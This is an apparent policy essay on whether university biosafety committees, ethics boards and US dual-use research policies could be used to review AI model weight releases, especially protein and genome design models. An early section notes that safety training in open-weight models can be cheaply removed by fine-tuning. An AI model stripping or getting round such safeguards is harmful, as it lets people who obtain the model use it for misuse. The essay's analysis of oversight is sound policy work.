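# Dual-use research oversight as a template for reviewing university AI model releases

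## University AI model releases and the committees proposed as a model for reviewing them

Dual-use research is research that can be used for harm as well as good. A study of how a virus spreads between mammals, for example, may help vaccine makers but also someone who wants to start an epidemic. Universities in the United States deal with such hazards through local committees and federal policies. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews work with engineered genetic material. An institutional review board (IRB) reviews studies that involve people. Since 2012, a series of government policies has required institutions to look for life sciences experiments whose results someone could misuse.

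Universities now publish AI models, some of which can design proteins or write stretches of genome, without needing a committee's approval. One remedy would be a pre-release review that someone other than the developers has to complete before the model is released. The committees that universities already run are the obvious template, but it is harder to say how well they fit, because releasing a model resembles running a laboratory experiment in some ways and publishing a journal article in others.

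### What a university group publishes

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function that takes an input, such as a sentence or a protein sequence, and computes an output using adjustable numbers called model weights. During training, a program runs the function on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over a huge body of data. The final weights hold what the model has learned, and they are stored as an ordinary computer file. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

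A research group usually publishes such a model in pieces. The paper, as a preprint or in a journal, describes the method and results. The code goes into a public repository such as GitHub. The weights go to a model hub, a website that stores models for download, with a short description and a licence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes one such hub, Hugging Face, as the central repository for open models, with more than 200,000 text-generation models. Uploading the weights makes the release open-weight. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model at once, out of the developers' sight, and can fine-tune it by continuing its training on new data of their own choosing. A skilled team that had only the paper and the code would still need the data and computing power to train the model again.

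The group can't take the release back, because deleting its file from the hub doesn't delete the copies others have downloaded. A licence may forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that this achieves much. They cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes although the licence ruled that out. Built-in safeguards are not much stronger. Developers train a language model to decline dangerous requests, but the effect of that training is stored in the model's numerical weights, which anyone who downloads the model can change. Fine-tuning can remove the safeguards cheaply. Özcan and colleagues note that this can also happen by accident, when a well-meaning user adapts the model to a harmless task and standard tests don't detect the damage.

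A laboratory experiment is easier to stop or reverse than a release of model weights, because the hazard is physical and its location is known. A biosafety committee that learns of a problem halfway through can suspend the work, have the samples locked away or destroyed, and let the scientists start again under stricter containment. But nobody can recall an escaped pathogen or a published paper that explains how to make one. Biosecurity writers call the risk from such a paper an information hazard, meaning a risk that arises from the spread of true information. A weight release is therefore probably more comparable to publishing results than to running the experiment. Even so, the reader of a paper has to understand the method and repeat it, while a person who downloads weights only has to run them.

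MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a US ban could still limit access to a model after its release. He grants that users can strip the safeguards from some open models within minutes. But most people get weights from a hub like Hugging Face or run them on rented servers at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and he argues that a ban could reach all of these companies. A banned model would go underground, where ordinary users wouldn't follow. This argument is reasonable for the largest commercial models, which need a data centre. It is much weaker for the typical university model, which may run on a single workstation, and weaker still for determined misusers, who are the concern of a biosecurity review.

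### Biological models and campus language models

University AI model releases fall into two groups that have little in common. One group consists of biological AI models, which learn mainly from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and predict or design biological molecules. RFdiffusion, from the University of Washington, designs proteins, and Evo, from the Arc Institute and Stanford, generates DNA. The users are normally scientists, and the output is a string of letters or a set of coordinates that has no physical effect until someone makes the molecule.

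*Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress, notes that a design must be physically synthesized and tested before anyone knows whether it works. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders at that stage, which might stop a dangerous design. The briefing also reports the view of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that AI could design sequences of concern that current screening tools would miss. Given that possibility, it would be rash to rely on screening.

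The second group consists of general language models, which learn from and produce text. Universities occasionally train one from scratch. Apertus, which two Swiss universities and their national supercomputing centre released in 2025, has up to 70 billion weights. Far more often, universities fine-tune a company's open-weight model, as a team from Berkeley and other universities did in 2023 when it built the chatbot Vicuna on Meta's LLaMA. The possible harms are broader (cyberattacks, fraud, advice on weapons), but the university's share in them can be small. If the base model is already widely available, a reviewer needs to know how much the fine-tuning added. A new biological model may have no public predecessor, in which case the reviewer has to judge the whole model.

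Size is a poor guide to which models deserve attention. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others, and they treat size as a rough proxy for capability at best. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a 2024 report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives an example where the proxy fails. People make sexual abuse images with open models that have well under 10 billion weights, the threshold above which a model counted as a "dual-use foundation model".

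### The IBC, the dual-use policy and the IRB

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) protects laboratory workers, the public and the environment from accidents with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, which are DNA or RNA that someone has altered or built. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines call for at least five members who together understand the science and its hazards. At least two must represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. The researcher describes the planned experiment and its containment to the committee. The committee must approve riskier work before it starts, but some routine work may begin as soon as the researcher notifies the committee.

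Dual-use policies protect the public from what others might do with research results. They originally covered dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning life sciences research whose results could cause serious harm with little or no change. Under the 2024 policy, the lead researcher flagged a project, and a local committee called an institutional review entity (IRE) then weighed its risks and benefits. The existing institutional biosafety committee (IBC) could serve as the IRE. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced that policy in July 2026 and was due to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). The new policy ends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous and could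 seriously harm society. Potential cases go to a single national panel, the independent third-party review body (ITPRB). The policy also relies heavily on attestations, which are signed statements that a project does or does not fall into a regulated category.

An institutional review board (IRB) protects people who take part in research, including those whose identifiable data or samples a study uses. US federal regulations require at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. The board reviews the study plan before anyone enrols, checks that the risks are reasonable and the consent is genuine, and can halt a study that goes wrong. Most other countries have an equivalent, called a research ethics committee.

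### What the law requires of a release today

No US federal law requires a university to have model weights reviewed before publishing them. In a briefing updated in November 2026, the Congressional Research Service finds no federal legislation that gives any agency broad authority over AI, either in general or in the biological sciences. The July 2026 dual-use policy does not apply to purely computational work unless an entity of concern, such as a country of concern, is involved. A White House policy of 5 November 2026 requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. It imposes duties on those suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on developers of the design tools.

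The government has a programme for examining AI models before release, but it does not cover university releases. The programme stems from an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, a law firm's summary, stresses that the order disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models. The review that followed is voluntary and lasts up to 30 days. According to unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and includes an assurance that it does not restrict open models once they are released. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* gives the same account of the 4 August White House meeting at which industry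 learned this.

The exclusion may not last. In *SCOOP*, a report for the Daily Signal, Mitchell (2026) wrote that officials at that meeting said an extension to open-weight models was under consideration. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that even companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model. The White House had still not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September, so outsiders couldn't check which models were eligible. An extension would hardly matter to universities, because the framework would still be voluntary and few campus models are anywhere near the state of the art. The later White House accord on AI safety is a one-page voluntary text signed by six companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility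 Accord* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the most powerful models, addresses universities more directly. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they engage in academic research. The exemption has made little practical difference because the bill's main threshold, 10²⁶ computing operations in training, was so high. Apertus, with 70 billion weights and about 15 trillion items of training text, took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per item of text.

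The EU AI Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It is doubtful whether this exemption covers weights on a public hub, where any company can download them. Even a university outside the exemption, however, would not face an approval committee. The Act gives free and open-source general-purpose models lighter duties, and even under the heavier duties, which are presumed to apply above 10²⁵ operations, the developer carries out or arranges the evaluations.

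A US law to close the gap would face a constitutional objection. NTIA reports that several groups argue that publishing model weights is protected speech under the First Amendment, because some courts have treated source code that way. It also cites a legal scholar, Alan Rozenshtein, who denies that there is a general First Amendment right to publish weights.

### Arguments for and against borrowing the committees

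The committees already exist, whereas a new national regulator for university models would need a statute, a budget and staff. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) has a chair, a meeting schedule and forms, and is used to making professors wait for approval. Researchers know the procedure and mostly tolerate it. An institution that ignores the NIH guidelines puts its NIH funding at risk, and the 2026 policy also works through funding. These funding conditions reach the developers that laws on frontier models leave out. A committee could also set standards for release, which are currently lacking. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted rule for when a developer should release weights, so one company may publish what another would consider too dangerous. Nothing suggests that university departments are more consistent.

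A committee would also have options between approving and refusing a release. It could ask a group to begin with managed access, giving the model only to users whose identity and purpose have been checked, and to publish the weights later if no serious problem turns up. One public comment to NTIA recommends much the same sequence to developers of large models.

However, regulators designed these committees to oversee research involving human participants, samples and laboratories. An IBC assesses what containment a pathogen needs, but a model file on a public server has no containment. An IRB checks whether participants have consented, while the people a misused model might hurt took no part in the study. The dual-use policies are the closest fit because they address what others may do with a result, though they usually concern results from experiments on organisms. The members' expertise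 has similar limits. A virologist may not know how to test what a protein model can do, and a computer scientist may not understand why its capabilities matter.

Another objection is that review would harm science more than it would help. NTIA notes that academic researchers normally share their work openly and build on each other's, and that restrictions on weights could hold back research on safety and bias and push talent to more permissive countries. If other countries don't restrict their own models, the risk remains whatever an American committee decides. The strength of this objection depends on how dangerous the models are, and there is little evidence about that. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA in 2024 that it knew of no published evaluation of how much tools like Evo or RFdiffusion would help a weapons designer. NTIA recommended that the government begin by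 collecting evidence. As of 2026, the Congressional Research Service still treats the question as open, saying that AI designs may pose new risks or may turn out not to be viable. A committee reviewing a particular model can't wait for the question to be settled, so it would often have to guess.

Most of the disagreement is about how the committees behave, so neither side can win it by describing them in the abstract. It matters whether their existing rules could cover a model, which is a file of numbers, or whether the scope would have to be rewritten. It also matters whether members can judge risks outside their own training, and whether two committees would reach the same decision on the same application, since a developer refused at one university may have a co-author at another. If an approved model does harm, somebody has to answer for the approval, and it isn't obvious who. Speed may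 be the hardest problem. Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, said in August, according to The Straits Times, that a regulatory regime for AI would be obsolete within 48 hours of getting through its own process. He was defending a voluntary federal scheme and was surely exaggerating, but a committee that meets once a month still has to address the problem of delay.

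## What biosafety committees and ethics boards are required to review

Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) and institutional review boards (IRBs) have to review only the work their rules cover. IBCs follow the *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, and IRBs follow a federal regulation called the Common Rule.

A research group at an American university has NIH funding for its laboratory work with engineered DNA. It trains a biological AI model on several hundred million protein sequences from public databases, and the model proposes new proteins with a chosen function. The group plans to upload the weights to a model hub on the day its preprint appears. It hasn't yet made any of the proteins.

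### Biosafety committees and the NIH Guidelines

The NIH (2024) guidelines cover physical molecules. NIH defines recombinant nucleic acids as molecules that can replicate in a living cell and are made by joining pieces of DNA or RNA, and synthetic nucleic acids as molecules made or copied by chemical or other means. If an institution receives any NIH support for research with such molecules, all its research of that kind must follow the guidelines, whoever funds it. The guidelines also define the "initiation" of research as a physical step, introducing the molecules into organisms, cells or viruses.

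The group can train its model, generate designs and publish the weights without starting anything the IBC has to review, because neither a sequence in a database nor a file of weights is a molecule.

NIH divides work with the molecules into six categories. The strictest requires approval from both the NIH director and the IBC, and covers giving a microbe a drug resistance that it isn't known to acquire naturally, if this could make a disease harder to control. NIH and the IBC must also both approve cloning genes for toxins so potent that their median lethal dose is below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, such as botulinum toxin. Transferring engineered genes into human participants requires approval from the IBC and every other applicable body. Most work with disease-causing microbes needs the IBC's approval before it starts. For less hazardous work, the researcher only has to file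 a registration when the experiment begins, and the committee can review it afterwards. The last category, which includes most DNA that stays outside living cells, is exempt.

For work that needs prior IBC approval, the lead researcher submits a signed registration document listing the source of the DNA, the nature of the inserted sequences, the host, the vector (which carries the DNA into the host), any foreign protein the host is meant to produce, and the planned containment. A group releasing a model couldn't fill in this form sensibly because it describes one experiment, whereas a protein-design model can produce millions of sequences, and its users choose which to make and in what host.

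The committee then checks the researcher's risk assessment, which NIH concedes is "ultimately a subjective process". The assessment starts with the microbe's risk group, from 1 (not associated with disease in healthy adults) to 4 (likely to cause serious or lethal disease, usually with no treatment available), and then considers what the experiment does to the microbe. If the genetic material comes from several sources and no parent organism is obvious, the committee also looks at what each sequence does, and initially assumes that it will work as it did in its original host. This assumption is little help with a newly designed protein, which may have no original host. Asking about function still suits a design model, though, and a reviewer of model weights could probably do the same.

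An IBC has at least five members, including two who represent the community, such as local health officials. NIH also requires specialists for some kinds of work, such as a biological safety officer for research at the two highest containment levels. Members may not review projects that they work on or have a financial interest in. The membership rules don't require anyone who understands machine learning, although a committee can bring in consultants.

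The IBC can approve or disapprove a project, and its review covers containment, facilities, procedures and staff training. If the guidelines don't explicitly cover an experiment, the IBC may not authorise it until NIH has set a containment requirement. By contrast, an unfamiliar kind of AI model can go online without waiting for any such decision. After approval, the committee reviews projects periodically, though the guidelines don't specify how often, and the researcher must submit any changes to the plan.

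If an institution breaks the rules, NIH can suspend, limit or end funding for the project and for the institution's other research with engineered nucleic acids. It can also require the institution to get NIH's approval in advance for any or all such projects. These penalties can affect colleagues who did nothing wrong, which gives a university a strong reason to police its own researchers.

A university could add model releases to what its institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews. The NIH Guidelines allow an IBC to take on other duties, and some committee offices already do. UCLA's IBC address, for instance, takes questions about the 2026 dual-use policy, which according to FASEB's *Washington Update* also requires universities to have an institutional review entity (IRE). However, a researcher who ignored a purely local rule on model releases wouldn't be violating the NIH Guidelines,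 so NIH's funding penalty wouldn't apply.

NIH has also tended to narrow the committees' work. In 2018 it proposed to clarify that their focus was biosafety, partly because some of their duties, such as reading consent forms, duplicated the work of IRBs and the Food and Drug Administration. Under the current guidelines, committees are therefore to focus on biosafety when a study involves people.

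### Ethics boards and the Common Rule

*Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the Common Rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher gathers information or samples through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information or samples the researcher uses. The rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It is narrower in this respect than the NIH Guidelines, which extend to privately funded projects on the same campus.

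The protein-design group has no human subjects. Its training sequences come mostly from microbes, plants and animals, and the human sequences in a public reference database don't normally identify a living person. If a few did, the project would probably still be exempt from review because the information is publicly available.

A university team that fine-tunes a language model on identifiable hospital notes needs IRB review, and the board must check that the study protects patients' privacy. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so the board would have good reason to ask whether the team plans to publish the weights. But it would be asking only whether the weights expose patients, and a team can often avoid that question by recording the notes without identifiers and promising not to re-identify anyone.

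The board receives the study proposal, any scientific evaluations that come with it and the consent form. Later it receives progress reports and reports of injuries. Its outside member may not be an immediate relative of someone at the institution. The board can invite experts to help, but they may not vote. Members with a conflicting interest may not take part in the review.

Approval normally takes a majority of the members present at a meeting, and at least one non-scientist must attend. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. If it rejects a study, it must give the researcher written reasons and a chance to respond. For certain low-risk studies, a single experienced member can approve the study but not reject it. University officials can block a study the board has approved, but they can't allow one to proceed without the board's approval.

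The ethics board must review most higher-risk studies again at least once a year, though this duty normally ends when only data analysis remains. It can suspend or withdraw its approval if researchers break its conditions or participants suffer unexpected serious harm.

A university that wants federal money for research on people must give a written assurance that it will follow the rule. Before any federally supported study that isn't exempt can begin, the university must also certify that an IRB has approved it. The agency can restrict the assurance or end its support early, whether or not an injured participant sues.

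### The clause on long-range effects

If the protein-design group recruited volunteers to test whether its software is easy to use, an IRB might have to review the usability study, but it would have no mandate to consider how others could misuse the published model. Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), the board asks whether the risks to participants are reasonable in relation to the benefits to them and the importance of the expected knowledge. It should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among those risks.

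The test counts only risks to participants, so it excludes harm to anyone else from published weights. One could object, with some force, that weights are a working tool and that their misuse a week later is neither long-range nor an application of knowledge, but that misuse would still fall outside the test. A separate duty to report unanticipated problems covers risks to "others", but only after something has gone wrong. A board may therefore weigh the value to society of a study's knowledge but not the harm that the same knowledge could do.

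The regulation gives no reason for the clause, but its only example of a long-range effect, the effect of research on public policy, suggests one. A study of welfare payments might lead a legislature to cut them, and a study of drug use might lead to harsher sentences. If boards could count such effects, they could refuse sound research because their members disliked the policies it might lead to. The effects also depend on decisions that other people make years later, which a local board can't predict well. The clause limits the board to considering what will happen to the people taking part, which it can reasonably judge.

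Deleting the clause would require boards to consider the political and social consequences of every survey and clinical trial they reviewed, and researchers on unpopular topics would probably suffer most. More than one department would also have to make the change for it to work properly. The Justice Department's version of the rule contains the same clause, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. If only the health department changed its text, a board would have to apply different tests to studies depending on who funded them.

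A narrow exception for the weights of biological models would do less damage to free inquiry, but it would not affect the protein-design model, which has no human subjects, so the test never applies to it. To reach that model, Congress or the agencies would also have to change what the rule covers and which risks boards weigh, which would leave little of the original rule.

The Common Rule may offer an easier route. It lets the head of an agency apply some or all of its requirements to classes of research that the agency funds but the rule doesn't otherwise cover. An agency could conceivably use this power to apply the voting rules and the requirement for written reasons to model development, leaving out the test of risk to participants, though it would still have to write a new test.

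### The protein-design model, stage by stage

The table follows the invented project from training to a possible trial in people.

| Stage | IBC | IRB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The group trains the model on public sequences | No review: there is no nucleic acid molecule | No review: there is no human subject |
| It publishes the weights | No review: nothing enters a cell | No review: there is still no human subject |
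| It buys DNA for one design and keeps it in a tube | Usually exempt | No review |
| It puts the DNA into laboratory bacteria | Often exempt, or registration at the start; prior approval for more hazardous work | No review |
| It transfers the gene into volunteers | Approval before the trial | Approval before the trial |

Even the first physical experiment may escape review. Researchers often test a design by having *E. coli* produce the protein, and the guidelines exempt much work with a standard laboratory strain, K-12. Work with the gene for a very potent toxin would need approval beforehand, but nobody knows the lethal dose of a newly designed protein until someone has tested it, so the group would have to guess from its similarity to known toxins.

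By then the weights may have been public for months, and anyone could be running the same experiment. A user at another university with NIH funding for such work would face the same rules. NIH encourages but does not require private laboratories without its funding to follow them, and someone with bad intentions would presumably ignore them. The IBC's control over physical work is therefore a poor substitute for reviewing the release.

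### Which powers would suit a model release

The power to require changes would transfer best to model review. Besides managed access, a committee could require further tests, a delay, or retraining without some of the data. The IRB's duty to give written reasons would help developers learn what to fix. The rule that university officials can't overturn a refusal would also help, because officials may be proud of a model and keen to announce it.

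Outside members would also be useful, but they'd need a different role. An IBC's outside members represent the people who live near the laboratory, but a misused model could harm people anywhere. A biosecurity specialist from another institution might represent those people better than a local official would. The ban on members reviewing their own projects could carry over unchanged.

Continuing review would only partly transfer to AI models. It works while a committee can still stop something, such as managed access to a model or the release of a planned new version. Once weights are public, a yearly review could only collect reports of misuse and inform the next decision. Similarly, the threat of losing funding might deter a university from skipping the review, but cutting funding can't recall weights that are already public.

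The triggers, risk groups, containment levels and consent requirements wouldn't transfer to AI model releases at all. Committees use these to determine which cases to take and how to decide them. A university that borrowed only the rest would have a committee with members, votes and sanctions, but no standard for judging a model.

### NIH's new biosafety policy

The guidelines are about to change. NIH (2025) launched an initiative to modernise biosafety oversight, citing the risks of fast-moving science and technology. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, the agency held six regional listening sessions and received more than two hundred comments before releasing a draft on 19 August 2026. In June, NIH (2026) had scheduled the final policy for the fall of 2026. The policy would take effect six months after final publication.

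NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains the full draft, which would widen the committees' work. The current guidelines cover only engineered nucleic acids and whatever contains them. The draft would also cover toxins, prions and naturally occurring microbes that cause human disease, and it would apply at any institution with any NIH funding. But it would cover only biomedical research "in laboratory settings", which it defines as research in facilities at one of the four biosafety levels, so in silico research would be excluded.

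AI appears once in the draft, in the definition of a novel agent or organism, which includes the example of an organism generated using synthetic biology together with AI. This fits NIH's position on the existing rules. According to NIH's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to its policies for researchers, the biosafety and biosecurity policies apply to AI work if it involves physical experiments covered by those policies.

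Some of the draft's procedural changes would still be worth copying. According to the NIH summary (2026), the current guidelines forbid delegated review, in which one member or a small group approves a project for the whole committee. The draft would allow it for several lower-risk classes of experiment, and a similar rule for models might spare most harmless ones a long wait. Approvals would expire after at most three years. Universities would have to publish their incident reports, as they already must with the minutes of IBC meetings held since June 2025, and could report near-misses confidentially to a new national data centre. Committees would also be expected to consider biosecurity measures "when appropriate", which brings deliberate misuse slightly closer to their remit.

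The draft policy would require a scientist to get permission from both NIH and the IBC to build a new AI-designed pathogen, but it would not require permission to publish the weights of the model that designed it. NIH asked commenters to point out inadvertent gaps in oversight, so someone may well have raised AI models.

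## What the US dual-use research policies of 2012 to 2026 require

US officials wrote the dual-use policies to address how strangers might misuse finished research, which neither an IBC nor an IRB has to consider. They have changed the scope of review several times since 2012. The two latest versions also mention in silico research, meaning research done entirely by computer. Neither version requires anyone to review a model before its release, but the wording of both is useful to anyone writing such a rule.

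### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The US government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) in March 2012, during a dispute over two studies of H5N1 bird flu. The policy required federal agencies to review the research they funded for DURC. A companion policy, issued in 2014 and in force from September 2015, required universities to do the same in their own laboratories.

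Both policies worked like a funnel. Reviewers began with a list of 15 agents and toxins, which included the Ebola and smallpox viruses, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, and botulinum neurotoxin. If a project used one of these, they considered whether it was likely to have any of seven effects:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection
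- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

If so, they judged whether someone could readily misuse the results. A project counted as DURC only if it met all three conditions.

Under the 2014 policy, the lead researcher had to notify the institutional review entity (IRE) of any work with a listed agent. The IRE, which needed at least five members, then assessed the work's effects and potential for misuse. The university had 30 days to report the result to the funding agency and, if the work was DURC, 90 days to send a draft plan for reducing the risk. The plan might change the experiments, tighten security or alter what the group published. The agency had to approve it, and the IRE reviewed it every year.

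A computer study of the anthrax genome didn't trigger this procedure, because it used no anthrax bacteria. Laboratory work on dangerous organisms that weren't on the list didn't trigger it either. The 15 listed agents and toxins didn't include the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, for example, although each had killed hundreds of people by the time universities had to comply.

### The 2017 framework for pandemic pathogens

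In October 2014 the government stopped funding certain experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It ended that pause in 2017 with a new framework. The framework covered any pathogen whose transmissibility or virulence had been enhanced and that was likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. It had no list of agents, and it exempted disease surveillance and routine vaccine development.

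The framework also moved the main decision from the university to the government. A funding agency such as NIH referred a proposal to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), where experts from several fields reviewed it before the agency could fund it. Their eight criteria included whether the science was sound, whether the benefits justified the risks, and whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well.

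The criterion about safer methods would suit AI models. A reviewer could ask whether a smaller model, or managed access to the same model, would serve the scientific purpose as well as an open-weight release. HHS never had reason to ask this, because its reviewers received only proposals in which the researchers expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen.

### The 2024 policy and its passage on computer models

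In May 2024 the White House merged these policies into one and gave universities a year to prepare. NIH (2025) explained to its grantees how the new policy would work.

Category 1 was DURC with a much longer list of agents. It included all the "select agents" whose possession US law already controls, every microbe in risk group 4 and most in risk group 3. The seven effects became nine outcomes, mainly because the drafters split some of the old entries. A project qualified if researchers could reasonably expect it to increase a pathogen's transmissibility, virulence or stability; make a toxin stronger or create a new one; change a pathogen's hosts; hide a pathogen from standard tests; help it resist treatment; defeat existing immunity; or make a host population more susceptible. As before, the work also had to have serious potential for misuse.

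Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPPs). It included the work that HHS had reviewed since 2017 and extended review to changes that help a pandemic pathogen evade human immunity.

The policy divided the work among the researcher, the IRE and the funding agency. The researcher assessed the project when applying for money and throughout the project. If it might fall into either category, the IRE decided which one and helped the researcher write a risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The funding agency then checked both documents and made the final decision, after a departmental review if the project was in Category 2. NIH planned to ask for the documents only once a proposal had a real prospect of funding, which would have spared most applicants the paperwork. NIH would receive reports on approved Category 1 projects once a year and on approved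 Category 2 projects twice a year.

The 2024 policy also encouraged institutions to oversee in silico research, whoever funded it, if the work could produce a dual-use computer model that directly enables the design of a PEPP or of a new biological agent or toxin. A university that ignored this broke no rule. The passage left a lot to judgement. A model that writes complete viral genomes would probably fit. The protein-design model from the previous section is harder to classify. A user might get a new toxin out of it, but whether the model enables this "directly" depends on how much else the user has to know.

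Still, this passage comes closer to model review than any other in these policies, because it concerned the development of the model itself and didn't depend on anyone handling an organism. A university could have used it as authority to send biological AI models to its institutional review entity (IRE), although the committee would have had to invent its own test.

### What was in force between May 2025 and July 2026

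The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety and security of biological research. Accounts differ on whether the order rescinded the policy or left it pending.

NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), published two days after the order, explains most of the confusion. NIH rescinded its own notice to grantees about the policy, and that notice is now marked "rescinded" at the top. But NIH had no power to rescind the policy itself, which came from the White House. According to NIH, the order directed officials to "revise or replace" the existing policies, which is different from abolishing them immediately. NIH also loosely called the 2024 policy "proposed", although the White House had issued the final text a year earlier.

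The 2024 policy therefore seems to have remained formally in force until 20 July 2026, although NIH was not applying it. The U.S. Government policy issued that day expressly replaces it, which would have been unnecessary if the order had already repealed it. The replacement came more than ten months after the order's 120-day deadline, which fell in early September 2025. It is less clear which local reviews a university still had to carry out in the meantime. The July policy also replaces the 2012, 2014 and 2017 policies, but it does not settle whether they had remained binding until then.

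A funding freeze mattered more to laboratories doing risky work than any of these texts. Under a June 2025 notice, whose terms the University of Maine passed on to its researchers, NIH would end its support for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research by foreign entities in countries of concern or in countries without adequate oversight. It would suspend support for all other DGOF research at least until the new policy was in place.

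The freeze didn't apply to purely computational groups, because the order defined dangerous gain-of-function research as research on an infectious agent or toxin. However, the order left no funder to promote the 2024 policy's passage on computer models. NIH was the natural agency to explain how an institutional review entity should assess a model, but it withdrew its guidance the day after the policy was due to take effect.

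### How the July 2026 policy works

The 2026 policy covers research with any biological agent, not just those on a list, if the work "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could also seriously harm society. The outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, Wain-Hobson traces most of them to the Fink Report of 2004, an early study of how biotechnology could be misused. A footnote in the 2026 policy adds mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules.

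Research that meets the definition can't receive federal money. "Potential DGOF research", which could lead to one of the outcomes, can receive it after review. An outcome counts only if experts in the field expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

The researcher must decide before applying for a grant whether the project meets either definition, and must sign an attestation stating the answer. If the project might meet one, the researcher and the IRE write a short risk-benefit analysis and submit it with the proposal. A designated university official certifies the application. The funding agency checks the attestation and looks for cases the university missed. If the agency is seriously considering the project, the researcher and the IRE prepare a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk, and the agency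 sends both to the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), a national panel. The panel should make its recommendation within 90 days, "to the extent practicable", or within 30 days in an emergency or a matter critical to national security. The agency makes its decision after receiving the recommendation.

After that, the IRE has to check the plan at least once a year. A researcher who finds that a project may have become DGOF must stop at once and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. The ITPRB may also audit up to a quarter of all negative attestations each year, which is sensible because the system relies heavily on researchers to report themselves.

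The ITPRB has a narrower job than the HHS reviewers, who could conclude that a dangerous experiment was worth doing. Its review has to ensure that a project isn't DGOF, and the plan it examines must change the experiments to keep them out of that banned category. Benefits still matter somewhat, since a footnote to the definition allows for weighing a contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm. But once a project counts as DGOF, no committee can approve federal funding for it. If universities copied this design for AI, they would need to define a class of models that nobody may publish, and the committee would decide which models fall outside it.

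The IRE must have at least five members with enough life sciences expertise to review potential DGOF research. The U.S. Government encourages but doesn't require universities to add people from the local community and the biosafety committee. The ITPRB needs experts in many fields, from microbiology and clinical medicine to ethics and law enforcement. The listed fields include cybersecurity but not machine learning, although the panel can add other relevant fields.

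The policy is unclear about which universities need an IRE. One part requires an IRE only at institutions that propose or support federally funded research with DGOF potential. The implementation section requires every institution that receives any federal life sciences funding to have one by mid-January 2027. FASEB's summary also uses this broader wording, under which even an institute that does only computational biology would have to set up an IRE.

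### Whether the panel and the guidance exist yet

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives agencies 90 days to set up the ITPRB and 120 days to publish guidance for universities, which puts the deadlines at 18 October and 17 November 2026. But its opening section allows 180 days for the guidance, which would move that deadline to January 2027.

Neither seems to have appeared by the middle of November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still advises institutions to watch for agency guidance. It includes NIH's new rules on buying synthetic DNA, released on 13 November, but nothing about a review panel. This suggests that NIH hadn't yet told universities how to use the panel. The panel could still exist, since a medical school's list could miss a White House announcement.

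NIH says that projects already identified as potential DGOF research remain paused until its own requirements are ready. The policy's route to approval is therefore untested, and nobody can say whether 90 days is realistic. It is too early to cite the ITPRB as evidence that a national panel would work for AI models.

The policies so far compare as follows.

| Policy | What brings a project under review | Who decides | Purely computational work |
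| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 and 2014 | One of 15 agents, one of seven effects, and potential for serious misuse | The local IRE classifies it; the funder approves the plan | Outside the policies |
| 2017 | An enhanced pathogen likely to cause a pandemic | The funder, after review by HHS | Outside the framework |
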